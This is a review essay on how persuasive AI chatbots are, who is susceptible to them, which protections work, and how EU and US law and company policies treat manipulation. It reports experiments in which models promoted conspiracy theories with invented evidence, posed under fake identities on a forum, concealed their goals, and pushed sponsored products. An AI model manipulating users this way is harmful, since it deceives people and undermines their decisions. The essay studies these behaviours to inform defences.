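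### Can an AI exploit the differences?

An AI can exploit individual differences by choosing whom to persuade or by choosing what to tell each person. The second strategy, personalization, helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves Ana 12 points and Ben 4, while another moves Ana 8 and Ben 2. Ana is more susceptible, but the first argument works better on both, so personalization gains nothing. If the second argument moved Ben 6 points instead of 2, giving each person the better argument would raise the average effect from 8 points to 9.

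Early studies made personalization look powerful. In 2024, Matz and coauthors had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), these messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones across four studies with 1,788 participants. The outcomes included how much people were willing to pay or donate and how persuasive they found the messages, though such ratings are weak evidence that people changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which an AI's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

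The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi, West and their coauthors had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, which Gizmodo lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4 percent of the time, not counting ties. This differs from Gizmodo's statement that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive."

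The paper also reports that GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent. This is the same result in another form, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a chance of 64.4 percent (1.812 ÷ 2.812). The plausible range is wide, from about 56 to 72 percent.

That result compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the data. In the earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 also did better than humans when neither had personal data, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .31). A clear result with the data and an unclear one without it do not show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. That would require a clear difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it.

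Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison with far more people in their *Science* experiments. They gave models the person's initial attitude and reasons, trained models on personal data, or used the data to select the most promising replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the models to supply facts helped about five times as much as personalization did on average.

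The researchers conclude that the argument that works best probably does not differ much from person to person. Some people may still be easier to persuade with any argument, and a scammer could profit from finding them even if he told them all the same story.

Fitting an argument to the listener could still be useful, even though the gain from advance data was small. A chatbot without that data still gets information about what a person cares about as soon as they reply. Hackenburg and his coauthors measured only what the advance data added to this information, and a person's age and party may add little once they have explained their objection.

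Personalization can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages tailored to the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. If a correct match gains 1 point over a generic message and a wrong one loses 2, a persuader has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for tailoring to help on average. Predictions as rough as those in Talk2AI might not be that accurate.

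Personal data may matter more for an ongoing relationship than for a single argument. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI every day for five days. Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations, and others had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long questionnaire. People's sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization affected how they shared information and sought advice. The AI was not arguing for an assigned side, so the experiment does not show whether it would have become more persuasive.

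### Who replies to a chatbot?

Experimenters pay people to talk with an AI, usually about a subject the experimenters chose. Outside experiments, people can ignore the chatbot, change the subject or leave. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Generating the chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, but the campaign still has to find people to read them. This reduces AI's cost advantage, though it would still be about a quarter to a half cheaper.

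In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7 percent replied. Of those who did, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Of every 10,000 voters, 170 replied and 17 to 34 stayed for at least an hour. If the chatbot changed the votes of a tenth of those who replied, the campaign would gain 17 votes. But those who stayed may have had far more exposure than participants in the *Science* experiments, whose conversations averaged nine minutes. They were also unlikely to be typical voters. Some probably agreed with the campaign already, and others may have wanted an argument or some company, so an average effect from an experiment could be too high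 or too low for them.

Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. But these advertisements were not conversations, and if they moved votes by less than a percentage point, as advertisements did in 2016, a four-point polling error would hide the effect. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also mostly failed. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Their failure supports the argument about attention, but it does not show that the messages would have failed to persuade people who read them.

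Tadepalli also suggests that people who take part in experiments do not hold their beliefs very strongly. That is doubtful, because most of them take part for money, and GPT-4 Turbo changed the minds of some firm believers in conspiracy theories. In the *Science* experiments, weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education made almost no difference to the results. People could also leave after two rounds of messages without losing their fixed payment, but many kept talking. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people would keep talking in everyday life, and weighting by age cannot correct for how much free time people have or how much they like discussing politics.

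### Could experiments understate AI's influence?

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a conclusion similar to Tadepalli's but gives more weight to the evidence against it. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in overall ability to influence people, which includes building relationships and influencing crowds as well as winning single conversations. Linch also questions how much the donation experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows about ordinary giving, since participants were donating fractions of a pound.

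However, researchers cannot ethically let an AI do everything a real manipulator would. Linch describes a covert experiment by Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Accounts run by GPT-4o invented identities, including that of a trauma counselor, and did better than about 98 percent of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, contractors who rated the model's written arguments placed it at about the 78th percentile.

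The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them does not show how much the lies helped. The forum's users had also asked people to argue with them, so the AI did not have to get their attention. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can change minds outside a paid study, at least among people looking for a discussion.

Tests that replace people with other AI systems may instead overestimate how susceptible humans are, as the results of *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggest. The paper tested people in a scenario similar to that of MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get another to hand over money.

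In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI's influence is within the human range today but could soon exceed that of the best human persuaders. Better arguments alone would not make people read a campaign's text messages, but a more capable AI might also be better at getting people's attention, or at forming relationships in which they already pay attention to it.

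Many people already give AI their attention by asking it for advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. Tadepalli's evidence concerns political messages and social media, so we can infer little from it about these conversations. Users still usually choose the topic, as in the eight-week experiment on basic income, so an AI with a hidden aim has its best opportunities to persuade them on subjects they raise, such as what to buy or whether to leave a partner.

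## Which protections work for which users and situations?

A person who asks an AI with a hidden aim whether to leave her partner is unlikely to discover that aim. The AI's developer could instruct it not to make things up, a separate program could warn her about it, or the website could ask for her own view before the AI answers. These protections address different problems, so one that works against invented evidence may not help a user who is in a hurry.

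A protection should also be selective. If it makes people ignore everything an AI tells them, some will avoid a scam, but others will reject good medical advice.

### Keeping the AI to the truth

The most selective protection so far is an instruction to the model. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments," its success in promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its success in arguing against them barely changed.

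In about 15 percent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the 7.3-point drop in the average persuasive effect largely to these conversations, but by a rough calculation, the conversations account for only 3 of those points. The other 4.3 points come from conversations in which GPT-4o did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, rather than 11.9.

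GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements, which also limits how much fact-checking can help. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims moved people 11.5 points toward the conspiracy theory, almost as much as the average conversation. Software that flagged only false claims would have missed much of this influence. Users can't check the claims themselves either, because the AI made about 35 per conversation.

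An accuracy instruction requires no effort from users, so it could protect careless people as well as careful ones. However, whoever writes the model's instructions has to include it, and a manipulator would leave it out. Refusal by the model itself is more robust. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in only 21 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63 percent and refused outright in 16 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88 to 97 percent, so developers evidently have to build in this resistance deliberately. Such resistance offers no protection if a manipulator can use a model with its safeguards removed, as Costello's team did with GPT-4o.

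Correcting false claims later can help when prevention fails. In Costello's experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims more than undid their effect. In the experiment with newer models, a similar follow-up preserved the effect of conversations that had argued against a theory, so people were not just agreeing with whatever they heard last. Outside an experiment, though, someone would have to find the misled people and persuade them to come back.

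### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Labeling a message or chatbot as AI has had inconsistent effects on persuasion, and a label adds little for someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for it using facts and had instructions to hide its goal. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its goal.

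Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label did not reduce the shift, even though 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in the group without a label also knew that they had talked with an AI.

Showing people the instructions worked much better than the warnings in the autocomplete experiments and in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. One reason may be that people can think of objections to a policy more easily than they can work out what a shopping assistant left out.

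Telling people that the chatbot had been ordered to conceal its goal may also have mattered, because it gave them a reason to distrust the chatbot. In Costello's earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, just telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment cannot show which of these had the effect.

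The study also can't show whether the disclosure made people more discerning or only more resistant. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more, but the researchers did not vary the quality of the chatbot's arguments. A similar disclosure might also halve the effect of an honest health campaign. The disclosure worked about equally well whether or not people supported the policy beforehand, but users may stop noticing it if they see it every day. It also depends on the operator telling the truth about the instructions.

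### Warnings during the conversation

A separate program could warn users without relying on the operator. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested one that shows an animated dog beside the chat. The dog barks when the program detects one of five tactics: flattery, bias toward a brand, claims to have human experiences, slipping in a topic the user did not raise, and harmful advice.

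The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with GPT-4o, which used these tactics in 10 of its 28 messages. Some participants got no protection. Others read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and half of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The rest got live warnings, which half of them could dismiss and the other half had to answer in writing. The table shows how often each group of 30 people followed the AI's suggestion after a manipulative message.

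| Protection | Followed the suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically clear effect. For example, half of the people without protection chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. But the groups were small, and the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 10 points. The briefings may therefore work too, and requiring a reply may not have made the warning less effective.

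The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and live warnings did not clearly change this. Recognizing a tactic also isn't enough to resist it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies in which training people to spot emotional manipulation helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

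False alarms could weaken the protection over time, because users who see them may soon dismiss correct warnings too. In half an hour, people in the group with dismissible warnings got about 13 each, and about 4 of those came after messages in which the researchers had not planned any manipulation. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that doctors can develop "alert fatigue" and that attempts to make people think can increase their reliance on a machine.

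### Less flattery and more stated uncertainty

Developers could also remove some of the cues, such as flattery. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people followed 77 percent of the suggestions that came with flattery, more than for any other tactic, and flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages. Reducing flattery is therefore a plausible protection, but this is weak evidence that it would work. Each tactic came with different suggestions, so people may have followed the ones that came with flattery because they liked the suggestions.

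Stating the AI's uncertainty works differently because it adds a cue. A line such as "the AI is 40 percent confident" takes almost no effort to use, so it could help people who would never examine an argument. But the number has to be accurate, and people have to act on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on food choices in which some participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did not choose clearly better than participants who saw only its explanations.

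### Making people stop and think

That experiment introduced "cognitive forcing" to research on AI advice. The term comes from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision, for example by having a doctor rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca and her coauthors asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

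Some people saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to do one of three things:

- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion
- make their own choice first
- click a button to ask for the suggestion

The table shows how often people made the right choice when the AI was wrong. People without AI removed the right ingredient 49 percent of the time and got the whole answer right 18 percent of the time.

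| Participants | Right ingredient removed, immediate suggestion | Right ingredient removed, forcing | Whole answer right, immediate suggestion | Whole answer right, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8% | 27% | 3% | 9% |
| High need for cognition | 8% | 29% | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition | 9% | 26% | 3% | 6% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, forcing reduced the harm, but people would still have done better without the AI. Forcing did not improve overall performance, because small losses when the AI was right cancelled the gains. People followed wrong suggestions least in the designs they trusted least and found hardest to use.

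Buçinca and her coauthors conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking. This makes sense, because people can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion. For the whole answer, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking gained 9 percentage points and low scorers gained 3, but the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 8 points. On removing the right ingredient, the gains were similar (21 and 17 points), and both were statistically clear.

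Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another study with a similar result, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

A protection that takes effort may therefore be least helpful to people who avoid effort. Buçinca and her coauthors suggest stricter forcing for these people, who, unlike high scorers, did not mind the forcing designs more than the simpler ones. But people could type anything to get past the written reply in the AI Watchdog experiment, because it had no minimum length. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform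 worse.

Making answers easier to check may be a better protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. A shopping assistant could describe every product at the same length and in the same format, so that even a hurried customer would notice that the recommended one costs more.

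Asking users for their own view before the AI gives its own takes little effort, and it helped trainee teachers resist bad recommendations in Yan's 2026 study. This protection is less reliable when the AI has a good argument. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, expert analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of the cases where Claude Opus 4.8 opposed them.

### When thinking harder helps the persuader

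Encouraging people to think carefully can even increase persuasion. In the invented example from the first section, careful readers move 12*p* points and careless readers move 5 + 2*p*, where *p* is the share of arguments that are strong. A protection that makes a careless reader careful changes persuasion by 12*p* − (5 + 2*p*) = 10*p* − 5 points. It reduces persuasion by 3 points when 20 percent of the arguments are strong, but increases it by 4 points when 90 percent are.

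Being persuaded by strong arguments is desirable if they are a fair sample of the evidence. But if the AI leaves out strong arguments for the other side, it can mislead even careful readers, who may find nothing wrong with the arguments it presents. The agent in the coin-flip trial usually left out strong opposing arguments.

Showing people the best case for both sides might protect them from a persuasive AI, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers could repeat the coin-flip trial and have half of the agents present the strongest case for each option before making a recommendation. If analysts followed the agent because they hadn't seen the arguments for the other option, those who see both cases should follow its assigned preference much less than 86 percent of the time. If they follow it just as often, they are probably deferring to the agent and not weighing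 its reasons.

Two-sided answers can still mislead users. An AI with a hidden aim could write a weak case for the side it opposes. Where the evidence clearly favors one side, giving both equal space could make a false claim, such as a conspiracy theory, look respectable.

### Feedback and second opinions

Feedback on an AI's errors addresses misplaced trust, and it helped students resist an unreliable AI in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But people can get this feedback only on questions whose right answers soon become known. Someone who takes an AI's advice about a pension may wait decades to find out whether it was good, and someone who leaves a partner on its advice never learns what would have happened otherwise.

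An independent second opinion can help sooner, because users who see a disagreement have a reason to look further. In a hypothetical example, one AI recommends a bad investment 20 percent of the time and a second does so 10 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on the same question only 2 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.1). If the second fails only on questions where the first also fails, both fail together 10 percent of the time, and the user will miss five times as many bad recommendations.

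Asking a second copy of the same model may therefore add little, since it will often make the same choices, as the agent in the coin-flip trial did when it had no assigned preference. Models from different companies might also agree for poor reasons, such as similar training data. Seeking a second opinion also takes effort, so people who trust the first AI completely are unlikely to do it.

### Should an AI detect vulnerable users?

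Chatbots could automatically detect which users need protection. If a user seemed isolated or in crisis, the chatbot might flatter them less, stop promoting products or suggest talking to another person. Other users would avoid the delays and warnings.

People seem to differ enough in susceptibility for it to matter whom a system protects. Costello and his coauthors used machine learning to estimate how far apart an AI could push people's belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing for it or against it. The estimated gap was 17.5 points for the least susceptible quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most susceptible. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent AI users and, to a small extent, more educated people were harder to move. Age, race, religion and politics made no clear difference, so a system that singled out older people, for example,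 would often have protected the wrong users.

These estimates also show that shielding susceptible people from all persuasion would deprive them of some of the most useful corrections. Someone an AI can easily talk into a conspiracy theory may be just as easy to talk out of one.

Detectors may also flag many users wrongly, because severe vulnerability is rare. In the study of conversations on Claude.ai, about 1 in 300 showed signs of it. If a detector caught 90 percent of these conversations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 90 correctly and 1,495 wrongly out of 30,000. Only about 1 in 18 flagged conversations would involve a severely vulnerable user. False flags matter little if the chatbot only becomes less flattering, but a great deal if it withholds advice or contacts someone.

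Detection also requires a program to read private conversations. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents considered their conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. A detector could run on the user's device to avoid sending the text elsewhere, although the AI Watchdog prototype ran on the researchers' server.

The most serious objection to keeping a list of people who are lonely, trusting or in distress is that a company could use it to sell them things and a thief could use it to choose victims. Deleting the list would not remove the danger entirely, because an AI can learn about people by talking with them. Gausen reports that in games with 16,000 people, AI systems were better than humans at getting players to reveal secrets. But with the list, a manipulator could find targets without talking to anyone first.

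No published experiment appears to have tested whether detecting susceptible users and protecting them reduces manipulation. Until one does, it is better to give everyone the protections that have few drawbacks for users, such as accuracy and less flattery. Detection is easiest to justify for signs of an immediate crisis, which a chatbot could respond to in the same conversation without storing a profile. Detecting manipulative messages instead of vulnerable people, as AI Watchdog does, also requires no profile, but it would probably miss truthful but one-sided arguments.

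### Reporting results by user group

A protection can lower the average effect of persuasion without helping the people who need it most. Suppose an AI moves 90 percent of users 4 points toward a false claim and the other 10 percent 14 points, for an average of 5. A new warning halves the effect on the first group and does nothing for the second. The average falls to 3.2 points (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14), so a developer could report a 36 percent reduction even though the most susceptible users are no safer.

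Many evaluations cannot reveal this because they do not involve people. According to Gausen, the most common tests check whether a model refuses to influence someone or have it talk with a simulated user. These tests are easy to repeat and can show what a model attempts, but finding out whom it persuades requires experiments with real people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is a partial model for better reporting. It gives separate results for policy, finance and health, compares three countries, and rejects a single score for manipulation. Participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how well they understood it. Evaluators could use questions like these to report results by type of user as well. It would be better to ask them before the conversation, since talking with a persuasive AI can change how much people trust it.

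For each group, evaluators should report the AI's effect compared with a control group of similar people, with a margin of error. They should choose the groups in advance, to avoid reporting differences that arose by chance. To get useful estimates for small groups, such as severely lonely people, they could recruit more of them than a representative sample would include, then weight the results when calculating the overall average.

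Evaluators who claim that a protection works better for one group than another also need to test that difference directly. The claim that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking is based mainly on a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in the other.

Finally, studies should report each group's results separately for true and false claims. If a warning cuts persuasion from 10 points to 5 for both, it has made people harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones. They have become more discerning if the drop occurs only for false claims.

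## Whom do laws and company rules protect?

Lawmakers usually identify vulnerable people by age, disability or poverty. The experiments on conversational AI point mostly to other people, such as those who trust AI, are unsure of their own answer or have little reason to check. Many of these people are not in any group that the law singles out. Some rules instead restrict techniques of influence, which protects everyone, but the main European rule applies only to serious harm.

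### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation." Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the law.

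Using such a technique or exploiting such a vulnerability breaks the law only if the system also materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. Under the first ban, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second ban omits this condition because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the groups it protects already have less capacity to make such decisions.

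The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. The first ban doesn't require intent to distort, so it can apply to a chatbot that learned manipulative behavior in training. It usually doesn't cover occasional invented facts if the developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The guidelines also take from consumer law the principle that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. This principle matters because GPT-4o moved people toward conspiracy theories almost as much as usual even in the conversations where its claims were most accurate.

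The harm threshold is harder to meet. Under the guidelines, it depends on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If a shopping chatbot led ten million people to overpay by €3 each, they would lose €30 million in total, but the ban probably wouldn't apply because no single loss would be significant. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured smaller harms partly because these could add up across a society.

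Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. That test could miss a chatbot that barely influences most users but strongly influences a few. The guidelines therefore let authorities consider the effect on specific individuals when the manipulation is personalized or mainly harms a vulnerable group.

### Protected groups and susceptible people

The second ban covers children, older people, people with disabilities, and people in situations such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority. It can also cover people because of temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can experience it, but a company that exploits lonely users may still violate the first ban.

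The table compares the second ban with the evidence on who is easier for AI to persuade.

| Group or situation | Covered by the second ban? | Evidence that AI persuades them more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Yes | No direct comparison with adults |
| Older people | Yes | Age made no clear difference in Costello and colleagues' experiments |
| Poor people and ethnic minorities | Yes | Race made no clear difference; more educated people were slightly harder to move |
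| Lonely people | No | No direct test |
| People who trust AI | No | Easier to move toward true or false beliefs |
| People unsure of their answer | No | Gave up correct answers more often |
| People without money or feedback at stake | No | Followed wrong answers more often |

The second ban can still be justified despite the mismatch, because a child or a person in debt may suffer more from the same bad decision, even if an AI is no more likely to talk them into it. The guidelines are partly based on this reasoning, since they treat a smaller harm as significant if it happens to a child. But they are also based on the assumption that the protected groups are less able to recognize or resist manipulation, which is largely untested for conversational AI.

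### The code of practice and enforcement

The AI Act places further duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

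The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines the last of these as strategically distorting behavior or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers." It emphasizes multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and both emphases fit the evidence well. However, the code covers risks to society, so it might not apply to a chatbot that seriously harms one lonely person unless the same thing could happen to many others.

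The code does not specify what a realistic test would look like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to define scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI content. If tests of those scenarios use only alert, paid volunteers, they will miss people who have stopped checking what the AI tells them.

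A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that the EU's AI Office now also enforces the rules on prohibited practices.

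The Commission gained separate powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. The first test of these powers concerns incidents at AI labs, not manipulation, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No authority appears to have publicly fined a company under Article 5 for manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerability, so nobody knows how much evidence of harm a court would require.

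### American laws on companions and minors

American states have focused on companion chatbots and children. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must tell the user at least every three hours that it is not human and remind them to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

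New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. It requires regular reminders to users of every age that the companion is not human, so it protects lonely adults as well as teenagers. But neither state's law restricts what a companion may argue for, and the reminders probably do little against persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra was just as persuasive when people saw a prominent AI label.

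California has since gone further to protect children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills in September that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The new laws also penalize technology companies for harming children (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). Limiting sessions reduces exposure, which is a reasonable aim even without evidence that children are easier to persuade.

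Congress is also focused on minors. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the package omits a "duty of care," a general obligation to protect young users that senators consider essential. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, which cover addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators who called the House package "toothless." Another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for companionship. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes the sponsor's concern about "unhealthy emotional dependence."

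Critics argue that such laws can do more harm than good. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and objects that many copy age checks and blanket bans from social media laws, where Ambrose thinks these measures have failed. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to another federal bill because it would override families' own choices about AI.

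### What companies promise

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI originally tracked it as one of four categories in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion there and left it to its usage policies, misuse investigations and the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

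By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Like the European code, this threshold concerns large-scale harm. In their research, though, DeepMind's staff treat manipulation as harmful in itself, even when it fails, because it undermines a person's reasoning. They contrast this with the AI Act, which covers manipulation only if the outcome is harmful too.

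The companies' rules for everyday conversations are broader. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in October 2026, told a model not to steer users toward its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. It adds that if Claude would not be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. These rules protect tired, trusting and lonely people without requiring the model to identify them.

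Models don't always follow such principles. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, usually complied when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. In the bookshop experiment, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pushed sponsored books. A company's principles are therefore weak evidence that its model will protect users until someone tests it under instructions from an operator who wants to manipulate people.

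Companies also set limits by age. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used account details and behavior to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it applies the stricter settings for teenagers when it is unsure. Adults wrongly given these settings can verify their age. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and the companion company Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. These measures don't help susceptible adults, except those given the teenage settings by mistake.

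### A confident professional and a tired shopper

In the coin-flip trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, expert analysts usually followed an agent's assigned preferences without suspecting them. Suppose a software company secretly gave such preferences to an agent used for real work.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability would not protect the analysts, who are skilled adults, but the ban on manipulative techniques might. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, and this agent would hide one of them. Harm to other people counts too, including harm to the farmers who depended on the analysis. But both options were defensible, so it would be difficult to show that the agent's choice significantly harmed anyone. The code of practice fits the situation better, since an analyst advising a government could be a high-stakes decision-maker under undetectable influence.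 It would require the model's developer to assess that risk, but it would not give the analyst a right to know about the hidden preference. California's and New York's AI companion laws exclude ordinary work tools.

Anthropic's disclosure test seems to cover this case, because the influence depended partly on the analysts not knowing the agent's hidden aim. But the test would not help with an agent that has no such aim. Even without an assigned preference, the agent in the trial made the same choices in most test runs, and analysts might have followed it just as readily.

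The second case is an adult who shops through a chatbot late at night and accepts its first recommendation. Fatigue plausibly makes people check less, though this is untested. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not apply, because fatigue is not a disability or a social or economic situation. The other ban could apply, because under the guidelines it covers techniques that exploit "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence." A close example in the guidelines is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

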